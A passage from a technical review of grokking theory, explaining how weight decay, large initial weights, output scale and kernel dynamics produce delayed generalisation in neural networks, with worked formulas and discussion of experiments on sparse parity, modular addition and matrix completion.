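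To see which units mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights until a prediction changed. Before the transition, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six units were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two. These units had been nearly inactive while the network memorised. Their weights started to grow rapidly shortly before the transition, while those of most other units decayed towards zero. The researchers describe this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that generalises poorly and a sparse one that generalises well.

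The sizes suggest how the sparse subnetwork computes parity. Eight units can compute it if each detects one of the 2³ patterns of the three bits, and Merrill and colleagues also constructed a solution with six. A solution with four units exists, but training did not produce it.

The useful coefficient c corresponds to the sparse subnetwork and the noise weights w to the dense one. The model reproduces the late growth of the sparse subnetwork and the decline of the dense one. Merrill and colleagues attribute the sparsity to weight decay, but in the model the noise weights decline without it. They saw similar behaviour when they reduced the weight decay coefficient λ from 0.01 to 0.001, but did not report a run without weight decay. Such a run would help to separate the two explanations.

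The dense subnetwork sometimes does more than memorise. When Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer on modular addition, its test accuracy before the transition matched the share of test pairs whose reverse was in the training set. The network had apparently learned that a + b = b + a before it learned to add. This could also explain the 19.9% test accuracy that Manir and Rupa measured before their network generalised, since they trained it on 20% of the table.

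Sparse parity does not always produce grokking. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports long plateaus in test performance on strings of 50 to 400 bits, using stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a small batch of examples. But *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* reports no delay in 15 runs on strings of 20 to 40 bits, using AdamW, a variant of Adam with decoupled weight decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also reports no delay on 20-bit strings when every step used the full training set. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify why their results disagree.

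Gning and Dohmatob's model leaves out the hardest part of sparse parity, which is finding the relevant bits. No single bit or pair of bits carries any information about the product of the three relevant bits. With 40 bits, a network has to build the product of the right triple out of 9,880 possible ones. In the model, the useful feature is already an input, and training only has to increase its weight. The formula therefore can't predict how the delay depends on the length of the string or the number of relevant bits.

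According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), stochastic gradient descent finds the relevant bits through continual progress that the loss and accuracy curves do not show, rather than by random search. Discovery may therefore also be slow growth, but its rate would depend on how the hidden units form the product of those bits, which a model that starts with the feature can't describe. Gning and Dohmatob name ReLU networks that learn sparse parity as the natural next case.

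## Large initial weights and slow norm reduction in nonlinear networks

In ridge regression, weight decay slowly removes the random starting weights while the student learns nothing new from its labels. In a network with trained hidden layers, the same slow shrinkage can also change the features, so the network may learn the rule only late in training. The theory of this case developed from experiments that deliberately induced grokking.

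### A favourable range of weight norms

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made networks grok on ordinary data by enlarging their starting weights and shrinking their training sets. They trained one network on 1,000 of the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in MNIST, with starting weights several times the standard size. It fitted these images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. Another network, trained on 1,000 film reviews with starting weights six times the standard size, fitted its data within about 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000, though without a sharp jump. Networks with standard starting weights showed no such delay on either task.

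To find the cause, they trained networks while holding the norm ‖θ‖ fixed at various values. On small training sets, the training loss was close to zero at every norm above some value w_c. The test loss was lowest near w_c and higher on both sides. A network that starts at a larger norm w₀ therefore first reaches a nearby solution that generalises badly, and weight decay then carries it towards w_c. If the norm shrinks as w₀e^(−λt), it arrives at

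t_gen ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/λ.

In a test of this on a student network trained to imitate another network, with starting weights twice the standard size, fitting time did not depend on λ, and generalisation time was proportional to 1/λ for λ between 0.03 and 1. If w_c is the standard norm and weight decay is decoupled, the formula gives 2,300 steps at λ = 1 and 77,000 at λ = 0.03.

A transformer learning addition modulo p = 113 showed the same 1/λ dependence over roughly two orders of magnitude, with standard starting weights. Its weight norm rose while it fitted the training data and later fell below its starting value. When Liu and colleagues started the network at 0.8 times the standard norm and held it there, the delay almost disappeared. They argue that a norm suited to memorising is too large for generalising, because the rest of the network has to learn on the order of p² separate pairs when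 the vectors representing the numbers are random, but only about p sums when they are well ordered.

The formula fails when weight decay is very weak. In this case, the digit networks generalised sooner than it predicts. A network trained to predict a property of molecules showed a late drop in test loss with no weight decay, where the formula predicts an infinite time to generalise.

Lyu and colleagues object that the norm alone can't explain why generalisation comes late. In a homogeneous network, such as a ReLU network of q layers without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c multiplies every output by c^q. The class with the largest output stays the same, so the same classifiers are available at every norm. The squared loss, which Liu and colleagues used for the digits, penalises outputs of the wrong size, but the predicted class still depends only on the direction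 of the weights. A favourable range of norms may exist, but one then has to explain why training reaches different directions at different norms.

### Leaving the initial kernel

The explanation of Lyu and colleagues starts from a network whose initial output is zero on every input. Let the starting weights be αθ̄, where θ̄ is fixed and α is large. Weight decay alone would shrink them to aθ̄, with a = αe^(−λt). Training adds a change of direction δ, so θ = a(θ̄ + δ). Homogeneity and a first-order expansion give

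f(θ; x) = a^q f(θ̄ + δ; x) ≈ a^q ∇f(θ̄; x) · δ.

While a is large, a tiny δ is enough to fit the labels. With two layers and α = 100, an output of size 1 initially requires a δ of about 0.0001. Halfway to time (ln α)/λ, a is 10 and δ is about 0.01. At (ln α)/λ, a reaches 1 and δ is as large as θ̄, so the expansion breaks down and the features change. Until then, the network behaves like a linear model on its initial features while its norm shrinks a hundredfold.

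Large starting weights also speed up fitting, whereas in ridge regression they slow it down. The neural tangent kernel grows as α^(2(q−1)), and so does the rate at which gradient flow corrects the training errors. In gradient descent, however, a larger kernel requires a smaller learning rate to keep training stable. The delay, counted in steps, can therefore grow much faster than ln α.

The theorems describe the limit in which α goes to infinity while λ falls as a power of α. For classification with the exponential loss, they show that at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ the network classifies like the maximum-margin classifier on its initial features. At some times between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, the direction of the weights nearly satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin of the whole network. For the squared loss, both results concern the minimum-norm solution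 instead of the maximum margin.

The KKT conditions are the constrained version of setting a derivative to zero. Every best solution of these problems meets them, but a poor solution can too, because the margin of a nonlinear network has many stationary points. Lyu and colleagues prove that the network leaves its initial kernel and approaches a stationary point, but not that this point has the largest margin or the smallest norm. The second statement also holds only at certain times, so it does not guarantee that the network stays near such a point.

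### Sparse classification

In a diagonal linear network one can follow the change of features exactly. The network computes

f(x) = Σₖ wₖxₖ, with wₖ = uₖ² − vₖ²,

and every uₖ and vₖ starts at α. Its output is linear in x but not in its parameters. As in Gning and Dohmatob's model, weight decay on the parameters acts as an L1 penalty on w once training has reached the best split between u and v.

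Under gradient flow, the training loss multiplies uₖ and vₖ by opposite factors, and weight decay shrinks both equally. Their product is therefore always a², with a = αe^(−λt) as before, and

wₖ = 2a² sinh(2mₖ),

where the vector m is a weighted sum of the training inputs. For large a, the mₖ are small and sinh is nearly linear, so w is itself a weighted sum of the training inputs, as in ordinary linear classification. For small a, sinh is nearly exponential and turns modest differences between the mₖ into large ratios between the weights.

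Suppose m₁ is twice m₂ and the larger weight, w₁, must equal 1. The smaller weight then depends on a as follows, with times given for α = 10.

| a | Time | Smaller weight w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.3/λ | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 4.6/λ | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 6.9/λ | 0.01 |

At time (ln α)/λ (the second row), almost nothing has changed. The solution becomes sparse over the next few multiples of 1/λ. This extra time is small compared with (ln α)/λ if α is enormous, as the theorem requires, but at α = 10 it is at least as long.

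Lyu and colleagues trained such a network on n = 256 examples. Each input had d = 100,000 coordinates with values of +1 or −1. The label was the sign of a sum of k = 3 of these coordinates, each multiplied by a fixed +1 or −1.

The maximum-margin classifier on the initial features maximises the ordinary, or L2, margin. By standard bounds, it needs about (R/M)² examples, where R is the length of an input and M is the margin. Here R = √d. The true weight vector, scaled to length 1, has three entries of size 1/√k, so the margin is at least 1/√k. The bound is therefore of order kd, or 300,000 examples.

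For the L1 margin, the absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, so the true vector has entries of size 1/k and a margin of at least 1/k. R is now the largest coordinate of an input, which is 1 in any dimension. The dimension d enters the bound only through a factor of ln d, which accounts for choosing a few coordinates out of many. The bound is of order k² ln d, or about 100 examples.

These upper bounds don't prove that the L2 classifier fails with 256 examples, but a direct estimate suggests it does. In so many dimensions the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the maximum-margin vector is close to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Its entries are about 128 in size for the three useful coordinates and typically 16 for the others. On a new input, the useful coordinates contribute 128 or 384, while the noise from the others has a standard deviation of about 5,000, so test accuracy is about 51%. The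 useful entries are still the largest, since the biggest of the others is only about 70, so the exponential growth of sinh can single out the useful coordinates when a becomes small.

In the experiment, with λ = 0.001, the network fitted its data quickly, stayed near chance on new inputs and then jumped to 100% test accuracy. The formula (ln α)/λ can't predict the time of this jump because ln α is negative. The starting weights had a total norm of 128, which is only 0.29 each over 200,000 parameters. Training was still lazy at first, because with so many coordinates each wₖ can be tiny. If the outputs must lie between 1 and 5, the formula for wₖ suggests that a must shrink roughly five- to tenfold before sinh stops being linear, which takes about 2/λ. Whether a starting weight counts as large depends on the network and the data, and the theorem does not specify the constant involved.

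### Misgrokking

Whether the late solution is better than the early one depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues drew normally distributed inputs, labelled each by which side of a random plane it fell on, and moved the two classes apart to leave a gap of 25. With 32 training examples, the diagonal network soon reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much longer training, test accuracy dropped abruptly to nearly 50%.

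A random plane depends a little on every coordinate. The L2 classifier can add up these small contributions, so the early solution generalises. The L1 classifier relies on a few coordinates that happen to separate the 32 examples. With 100,000 coordinates again, the gap shifts each class by only about 0.04 in a typical coordinate, while the noise has standard deviation 1. A few coordinates therefore give almost no information about a new input's class.

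Both cases have the same mechanism and the same timescale of 1/λ. A theory of when a network leaves its initial kernel therefore predicts when test accuracy will change, but predicting whether it will rise or fall requires knowledge of the task.

### Completing a multiplication table

Lyu and colleagues also studied a regression task in which the network fills in a 97 × 97 table with entries ij/97² after seeing 5% of them. The table has rank 1, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row. The model is W = UUᵀ − VVᵀ, with U and V both starting as α times the identity matrix.

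To first order, the output for entry (i, j) depends only on the parameters at positions (i, j) and (j, i). Fitting one entry therefore changes no other entry except its mirror image, and the kernel solution leaves all other unobserved entries at zero. The error on an observed entry off the diagonal shrinks by a fraction 8ηα²/n per step. With n = 470, α = 10 and η = 0.1, this fraction is about 0.17, which agrees with the roughly ten steps that the network took to fit its data. At α = 100 it would exceed 17, and gradient descent would diverge unless η were reduced by a factor of at least about eight.

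With λ = 0.0001, the predicted transition is at

(ln α)/(ηλ) = 2.3/0.00001 ≈ 230,000 steps.

As in the diagonal network, the formula gives the time at which the features can start to change. Here UᵀV stays equal to a² times the identity, and the eigenvalues of W take the place of the weights wₖ. The test loss dropped after roughly a million steps, which is later than predicted by seven or eight multiples of 1/(ηλ), each equal to 100,000 steps. The formula gets the order of magnitude right at best, and a single run can't test the dependence on ln α.

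The smallest ‖U‖² + ‖V‖² for a given W is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues, known as the nuclear norm. Minimising it favours matrices of low rank, for the same reason that an L1 penalty favours sparse vectors. For this task, Lyu and colleagues prove that if enough entries are known and the starting weights contain a little randomness, gradient flow ends with high probability at a global minimum of the penalised loss, not just a stationary point, with a recovery error that vanishes as λ goes to zero. The theorem therefore bounds the final test error, but it does not give the time needed to reach it.

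It doesn't cover the experiment either. The number of known entries has to be of order μ⁴d ln²d, where d is the number of rows and μ measures how unevenly the information is spread over them. For the multiplication table, μ is about 3. Even if the unstated constant is 1, the condition requires about 160,000 entries, but the whole table has only 9,409.

### The modular addition runs

Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97. Their theorem's smoothness condition excludes ReLU units, but the network still followed the predicted trends. When they raised α from 1 to 100, with the output weights set to zero so that the initial output did not grow, the jump in test accuracy came later. At a fixed learning rate, the formula predicts a shift of (ln 100)/(ηλ), or 23 million steps. Stronger weight decay made the jump come earlier, until the decay was strong enough to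 destroy training accuracy as well. At α = 1 the formula gives no delay, but the network took about 10 million steps, or 2/(ηλ). This again suggests that ln α describes how the delay changes, not its full length.

Without weight decay, test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% as the flow time increased from 10^100 to 10^10,000. Lyu and colleagues reached such times by dividing the learning rate by the training loss, which compensates for the shrinking gradients of the cross-entropy. Prieto and colleagues attribute this result to the squared loss, but the set-up Lyu and colleagues describe uses the cross-entropy. With exact arithmetic and unlimited time, this network therefore generalises with or without weight decay, but weight decay makes generalisation practical to reach on a computer.

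### Drifting along the perfect fits

The theorems of Lyu and colleagues require a homogeneous network and very large starting weights. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) require neither in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. They assume that the loss is smooth and that gradient flow without weight decay stays bounded and reaches a smooth surface of local minima. They also assume that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed positive amount in every direction that leaves this surface. In an overparameterised network, the surface typically consists of weight settings that fit the training data perfectly.

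As λ goes to zero, training splits into two phases. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay and approach the surface. The second phase appears on the slower clock τ = λt, where the weights follow

dθ/dτ = −P(θ)θ.

Here P(θ) keeps only the part of a vector tangent to the surface at θ. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and the gradient of the training loss cancels the part of this pull that would worsen the fit. The remaining part reduces the norm as steeply as the surface allows. The network stays at its first fit if λ is zero, but with any positive λ it eventually drifts away unless the norm is already stationary along the surface there. In linear regression the surface is flat, and the equation reproduces the decay of the unconstrained weights in a time of order 1/(ηλ).

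When the perfect fits form a curved surface, a network's features can change as it moves along that surface. Consider a network f(x) = uvx with a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1. Its perfect fits form the curve uv = 1. Under gradient flow with weight decay λ, u² − v² decays exactly as e^(−2λt), so a network that first fits the example at u = 10 and v = 0.1 moves slowly to u = v = 1. Its kernel u² + v² drops from 100 to 2, but uv is 1 throughout, so its predictions and test error stay the same.

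Boursier and colleagues note that their result concerns only optimisation and does not by itself imply an improvement in test loss. Even where reducing the norm changes the predictions, the model generalises only if the minimum-norm solution fits the true rule. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example with three weights and one training example, whose inputs are all 1 and whose label is 3. The model first reaches the plane w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 3 and then moves straight to (1, 1, 1), which is the rule for adding three numbers. If the true rule were 2x₁ + x₂, the training example would have the same label, and the model would still end at (1, 1, 1).

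The theorem gives the second phase a timescale of 1/λ but does not determine how many multiples of 1/λ generalisation takes. Boursier and colleagues trained a factorised model on half the entries of a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, with λ = 0.001. The model fitted these entries by about time 1. Around time 100, all but three of its singular values, which measure the strength of its independent patterns, began to decay. The model had recovered the full matrix by about time 10,000, or 10/λ. The theorem does not cover classification of separable data, because without weight decay the weights grow for ever and never reach a surface of minima.

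Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay. Liu and colleagues' molecule experiment, which used the squared loss and no weight decay, is a counterexample. Randomness in training can also make a network drift among solutions that fit the training data perfectly. Lyu and colleagues restate an earlier theorem about a diagonal network that learns a sparse linear rule while fresh noise is added to the label at every step. The noise moves the network towards flatter minima over about 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, so halving the learning rate quadruples the delay instead of doubling it. The theorem also shows that the test loss goes to zero, given on the order of k ln d examples.

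All these results concern gradient descent or gradient flow. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) extends the result about how fast the norm shrinks to other optimisers, including AdamW, Muon and Lion. With weight decay, each shrinks the norm geometrically once the gradient of the training loss is small. This doesn't establish that the weights take the steepest path along the surface.

### Penalties other than the Euclidean norm

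Weight decay penalises the Euclidean norm, but other penalties can cause the same kind of delay. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, add a general penalty λh(θ) to the training loss. They prove that if λ is small, training first fits the data near the starting point. Afterwards h comes within about ε of its lowest value among the perfect fits in roughly

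D²/(ηλε) steps,

where D is the distance from the first fit to the final solutions. (The result for h assumes that some final solution also fits the data perfectly.)

The theorem gives this as an exact condition on the time, but ridge regression shows that it can only be an upper bound. In ridge regression, the squared size of the unconstrained weights falls from D² to ε in ln(D²/ε)/(2ηλ) steps. With D = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 2.3/(ηλ), compared with 100/(ηλ) from the theorem. Both times scale as 1/(ηλ), but the prefactor depends on the penalty. An L1 penalty moves each unconstrained weight by a fixed amount ηλ per step, so the delay should grow in proportion to the distance the weight has to move. Weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the weight per step, so the delay is logarithmic in D²/ε.

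Notsawo and colleagues tested the L1 case on a vector of 100 unknowns, five of them non-zero, using 30 linear measurements. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.00001, the penalty takes about a million steps to move a weight by 1. Gradient descent fitted the measurements early and recovered the vector much later. Across runs, the generalisation time was proportional to 1/(ηλ) and to the largest distance between a weight in the least-squares solution and its true value. A stronger penalty shortened the delay but left a larger final error.

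Weight decay can't solve this task in a plain linear model. With large initial weights, the recovery error fell abruptly late in training but levelled off far above zero, which has been called "grokking without understanding". Thirty random measurements leave about 70% of the vector's squared length undetermined, and weight decay only removes the contribution of the random initial weights, as in ridge regression.

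Adding layers changes what weight decay favours. When each weight was a product of more than two factors, training with large starting values and a small weight decay did recover the vector. With small starting values, it did so without any penalty. So the penalty on the parameters matters less than the penalty it implies for the function the network computes.

The pattern also held in a ReLU network that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the table. The network grokked under both L1 and nuclear-norm penalties, and a smaller ηλ lengthened the delay in each case. Earlier experiments with transformers had found no grokking under L1 penalties, so whatever prevented it there does not apply to every network. Under the L1 penalty, the Euclidean norm rose while the network generalised, as it did in Prieto and colleagues' run with StableMax.

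For sparse vectors and low-rank matrices, Notsawo and colleagues also bound the recovery error. The bound requires measurements under which no other vector of equal or smaller L1 norm fits the data, or the corresponding condition on the nuclear norm for matrices. With independent random inputs, the squared recovery error is proportional to the test loss, so these theorems guarantee generalisation within a stated time, but they don't prove that it comes late. The bound on how closely the early solution follows least squares has 1 − ρ in its denominator, where ρ is the largest factor by which a training step can multiply an error. With fewer measurements than unknowns, some errors don't shrink, so ρ equals 1 and the bound is infinite. The evidence for the delay in these tasks is therefore experimental.

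## Feature learning that starts late

Processes other than weight decay can also change a network after it has fitted its training data. Kumar and colleagues describe grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training, and illustrate this with a small network that groks without weight decay. They reduce the network's behaviour to a few summary variables but don't obtain a formula for the delay before it generalises.

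### A network that learns a quadratic rule

Each input x has D coordinates, which are independent normal draws with variance 1/D. The label is y = ½(β·x)², where β is a fixed direction that the network has to find. The network has N hidden units:

f(x) = (G/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (χ/2)h².

Training changes only the weights wᵢ. The constant G is the output scale, and χ sets how strongly the units respond to squares. (The paper writes α and ε for these.) Because φ is quadratic, the output depends on the weights only through their mean w̄ and the matrix M = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ:

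f(x) = G w̄·x + (Gχ/2) xᵀMx.

This equals the label on every input when w̄ = 0 and GχM = ββᵀ. Two hidden units are enough, one pointing along β and the other in the opposite direction.

The neural tangent kernel depends on the same two quantities. Up to a constant factor, it is

K(x, x′) = (x·x′)[1 + χ w̄·(x + x′) + χ² xᵀMx′].

In a wide network w̄ starts at zero and M at the identity matrix, so the initial kernel is x·x′ + χ²(x·x′)². Its eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions of the input and 2χ²/D² for products of two different coordinates. (The main text of the paper has χ instead of χ², but the derivation in its appendix gives the square.)

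A kernel method needs a number of examples roughly equal to the inverse of the eigenvalue, which is about D for a linear rule and D²/(2χ²) for a quadratic one. The quadratic rule takes more examples because the kernel method has to learn a separate coefficient for each of about D²/2 products. A network that changes its features only has to find the D entries of β, so a number of examples proportional to D can be enough. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect grokking when the number of examples is above D but below about D². With D = 100 and χ = ½, the range is about 100 to 20,000 examples, using D²/(2χ²) as the upper limit.

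### Misalignment, data and a lazy start

Grokking in this model requires an initial kernel that matches the rule badly, an intermediate amount of data and a lazy start.

The mismatch matters because the initial kernel fits linear functions first. The label is the same for x and −x, so no linear function helps predict it on new inputs. But on n training examples, linear functions explain a share D/n of the label variation by chance, like the noise features in the classifier of Gning and Dohmatob. With n = 2D, a least-squares fit of linear functions would halve the training error and double the test error, compared with always predicting the average label. This explains why the test loss can rise before it falls.

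Kumar and colleagues saw this sequence when they trained the network on 120 examples. The linear part of its output grew and then shrank, and the network grokked. With 50 examples it never generalised. With 500 the linear part stayed small, and the training and test losses fell together.

Changing the match between the initial kernel and the labels changed whether and when the network generalised. It generalised at once when the labels were the top eigenvector of the initial kernel matrix, grokked when they were the 70th, and never generalised when they were the 100th. In another experiment, adding a small amount of the final solution to the starting weights removed the early rise in test loss.

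A bad match also makes it harder for training to stay lazy. In lazy training, the squared distance the parameters move is proportional to yᵀK⁻¹y, where y lists the training labels. This is large when the labels lie along eigenvectors of K with small eigenvalues. If n is a few times D, then under the initial kernel, linear errors shrink at an average rate of n/D and most other errors at a rate of about χ². A small χ therefore leaves a training error that keeps changing the weights after the linear part has settled. In the experiments, smaller χ lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn features.

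### Output scale and the mean-field equations

A large G makes training lazy. Kumar and colleagues subtract the network's initial output, which would otherwise be huge, and divide the learning rate by G² so that the output initially changes at the same rate for every G. Increasing G then lengthened the delay, and decreasing it removed the delay. In the limit of infinite G, the network keeps its initial kernel and never generalises well, so a lazy start delays generalisation only if training eventually stops being lazy.

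Multiplying the starting weights by α had nearly the same effect as multiplying G by α². Two-layer networks with the same α²G moved a similar distance relative to their starting weights and reached similar test losses. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the large starting weights used by Liu and colleagues cause grokking by making training lazy.

To predict the loss curves, they use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces many interacting variables with a few typical ones in a random environment. They let D and n go to infinity with the dimension ratio γ = D/n and the number of hidden units N held fixed. For small γ, the gap between the losses is then approximately

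L_test(t) − L_train(t) ≈ (2Gγ/N) Σᵢⱼ ∫₀ᵗ Rᵢⱼ(t, s) Cᵢⱼ(t, s) ds.

Here R measures how much a small change to the weights of unit j at time s affects the weights of unit i at time t, and C measures how similar the two units' gradient signals are at those times. The gap arises because each training example changes the weights, which affects the model's later prediction on that same example. With more examples per dimension, this influence is a smaller part of the total.

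If G is small, the network's output is negligible at first, and the alignment A = wᵢ·β/D of each unit with the rule grows as dA/dt = (3χ/2)A. Both losses start to fall at about

t ≈ (2/(3χ)) ln(1/(A₀G)),

where A₀ is the initial alignment. Generalisation still takes time in this case, but fitting takes just as long, so there is a plateau without a delay.

Kumar and colleagues compared these predictions with networks of two hidden units and 3,500 input dimensions. The equations must be solved numerically, and they do not determine the exact sample size or training time at which the network starts to generalise. The formula for the gap is an expansion in γ, so it is least accurate when examples are scarce.

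### Output scale on other tasks

Kumar and colleagues repeated three earlier grokking experiments, changing the output scale G but not the starting weights. On the MNIST digits, where Liu and colleagues had induced grokking with large starting weights, lowering G to 0.0001 removed the delay. A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW and cross-entropy loss showed almost no delay at G = 0.15. A student network trained to imitate a teacher network also showed no delay at small G, and a longer delay at large G.

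The student-teacher result is the weakest of the three, because the delay on that task depends on the accuracy tolerance, which was set to 0.001. For the transformer, G changes both the cross-entropy and the speed of feature learning. Kumar and colleagues also say that the effect of optimisers such as Adam on grokking is still poorly understood.

Later measurements contradict the idea that a network keeps its initial kernel until it groks. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that both the internal representation and the output layer change before the test accuracy rises. It also cites measurements by Zheng and colleagues (2024), who tracked the distance between the kernels K₁ and K₂ at two moments of training,

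1 − ⟨K₁, K₂⟩/(‖K₁‖‖K₂‖),

where ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. This distance ignores the overall size of the kernel, and it already changed considerably before grokking began. Leaving the lazy regime is therefore not enough for generalisation. The new features also have to suit the task, and they may take much longer to do so.

### Grokking with a rising weight norm

Kumar and colleagues trained a modular addition network that grokked while its weight norm rose, which is a counterexample to explanations that rely on a shrinking norm. The network had 100 hidden units and learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the 529 pairs. They trained it by plain gradient descent on the squared error, without weight decay. They got the same result with other small primes, and the norm also rose in the quadratic task.

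They use this example to challenge two accounts of grokking. In Liu and colleagues' account, the norm shrinks into a range that favours generalisation. In the account by Varma and colleagues (2023), the network switches from a memorising to a generalising mechanism because the generalising one achieves the same loss with a smaller norm. The example and Prieto and colleagues' run with StableMax both refute the claim that grokking always requires the norm to fall.

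But weight decay may still matter in networks that have it. In Kim's modular addition network, the generalisation time scaled with 1/(ηλ). The results are compatible if feature learning and weight decay can each end the plateau. As λ decreases, the generalisation time should then grow as 1/(ηλ) until feature learning without weight decay is faster, and then level off. The digit networks of Liu and colleagues behaved this way at the weakest weight decay settings. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help a network leave the lazy regime by forcing its kernel to change.

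### Balance between layers

Some models are simple enough to show exactly what makes training lazy. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, review networks without nonlinear activations, whose output is a product of weights. The simplest learns a single coefficient c = ab with target c\*. If its input has variance 1, gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(c\* − ab) and db/dt = a(c\* − ab).

It follows that the imbalance B = a² − b² never changes. Since (a² + b²)² = B² + 4c², the two equations combine into one:

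dc/dt = √(B² + 4c²) (c\* − c).

The square root is the kernel. If |B| is much larger than both the initial and the target coefficient, the kernel is almost constant and c approaches its target exponentially, as in linear regression. If B is zero, the kernel is proportional to c, so a small c grows slowly at first and quickly later, like the useful coefficient in Gning and Dohmatob's model. The table shows three starting points for c\* = 1.

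| Starting a | Starting b | Imbalance B | Kernel at start | Kernel at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100.02 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 200 | 2 |

The last row shows that large weights alone don't make training lazy. Exact solutions for square linear networks with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ lead to the same conclusion when W₂W₂ᵀ − W₁ᵀW₁ starts as a multiple of the identity. If this difference is large, the layer with larger weights barely changes, but if it is small, training is rich even with large weights.

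Weight decay can turn lazy training into rich training here by shrinking the imbalance as e^(−2λt). In the diagonal network that Lyu and colleagues study, for example, each weight wₖ = uₖ² − vₖ² equals (uₖ + vₖ)(uₖ − vₖ), a product whose factors start at 2α and 0. The imbalance therefore starts at 4α². It falls to the order of a target of size 1 after about (ln α)/λ, which is the transition time they prove.

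Nam and colleagues assume training on the whole distribution of inputs, so training and test loss are the same in their solutions. These solutions explain sudden learning but not a delay between fitting and generalisation, which requires a finite training set. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2025) uses dynamical mean-field theory to reduce gradient flow in high-dimensional diagonal networks to a low-dimensional process. From this it derives how fast the loss converges and how that speed trades off against generalisation.

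In diagonal networks, feature learning is also easy to distinguish from a delay with fixed features. In the kernel, each input coordinate k has a strength aₖ² + bₖ². The network is learning features if the strengths of the useful coordinates grow relative to the rest, but is effectively performing linear regression if all the strengths stay in the same proportions throughout the delay.

### Weight decay that drives the kernel

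Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose that weight decay causes feature learning through the training error it leaves behind. They study homogeneous networks trained on the squared error. Let r = f − y be the errors on the training set. With q layers and a loss of ½‖r‖² plus weight decay, gradient flow gives

dr/dt = −(K + qλ)r − qλy.

While K stays fixed, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ν settles at a fraction qλ/(ν + qλ) of the label's component in that direction. In a two-layer network, this fraction is 2% for ν = 100λ, 17% for ν = 10λ and 67% for ν = λ. Training accuracy can reach 100% while these errors remain. They are largest, as a fraction of the label's component, where the initial features represent the labels worst.

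The remaining errors then change the kernel. To calculate how, Pracher and colleagues follow a single Fourier component of modular addition, a wave-like pattern over the p possible numbers. Let k be the kernel's strength in this direction, and let r and y now stand for the components of the error and the label. In a two-layer network,

dr/dt ≈ −(k + 2λ)r − 2λy and dk/dt ≈ −mr − 2λk,

where m measures how much correcting the error strengthens the kernel. They assume that m is positive and roughly constant and that other Fourier components don't interfere. The error settles quickly, which leaves

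dk/dt ≈ 2λ(my/(k + 2λ) − k).

The strength k therefore changes on a timescale of 1/λ and approaches k\* = −λ + √(λ² + my). Suppose that k starts at k₀ after fitting and that the network generalises when k reaches k_g. For weak decay, solving the equation gives a delay of about

ln[(k\*² − k₀²)/(k\*² − k_g²)] / (4ηλ) steps.

Stronger weight decay shortens the delay at first, but it also lowers k\*. As k\* approaches k_g, the delay grows logarithmically without limit, and once k\* falls below k_g, the network never generalises. If the decay is stronger still, the network can't fit its training data either. Test accuracy can rise abruptly even though k grows smoothly. Each test example becomes correct at its own value of k, and if these values are close together, most examples become correct at nearly the same time.

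The equations don't guarantee that weight decay strengthens useful features. They also describe the one-example network f = uvx, for which m is 4uv. That network's kernel fell from 100 to 2 without improving its predictions. The value of k grows only if it starts below k\*, and whether it does depends on the network and the task.

To test the predicted timing, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23, using 84 learning rates and 90 weight decay settings. Among the networks that eventually exceeded 90% test accuracy, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% scaled as 1/(ηλ). But 71% of the test pairs appeared in reverse order in the training set, so a network could pass 10% by learning only that a + b = b + a. A grid of 1,890 one-block transformers is better evidence, because the step at which their test accuracy first reached 80% also scaled as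 1/(ηλ), with a median of 0.92/(ηλ). These transformers do not satisfy the theory's assumption of homogeneity.

The grids give less support to the detailed model of kernel growth. For the two-layer networks, Pracher and colleagues fitted k₀, k_g and my to the boundary between runs that generalised within 24,000 steps and those that did not. The fitted k_g is only 0.03% larger than k₀, and they had to multiply the predicted time by about 25. They acknowledge that the fit tests how the time depends on η and λ and does not measure how much the kernel grows. At weak decay, the learning rate at the boundary fell as λ^(−1.17), but the fitted curve falls as λ^(−0.90).

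### Evidence that the features matter

Pracher and colleagues point out that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) can't establish that a network is learning features, because ridge regression has the same scaling even though its features never change. Distinguishing feature learning from training on fixed features requires other measurements.

Kumar and colleagues compare the test loss in the quadratic task with the lowest loss that kernel regression achieves on the initial features. A network whose test loss falls below this level must have changed its features. They also track how closely M aligns with ββᵀ, which they can do only because they know the rule in advance. The comparison with kernel regression also works when the rule is unknown, and it is most informative where the initial kernel generalises badly, as on modular addition.

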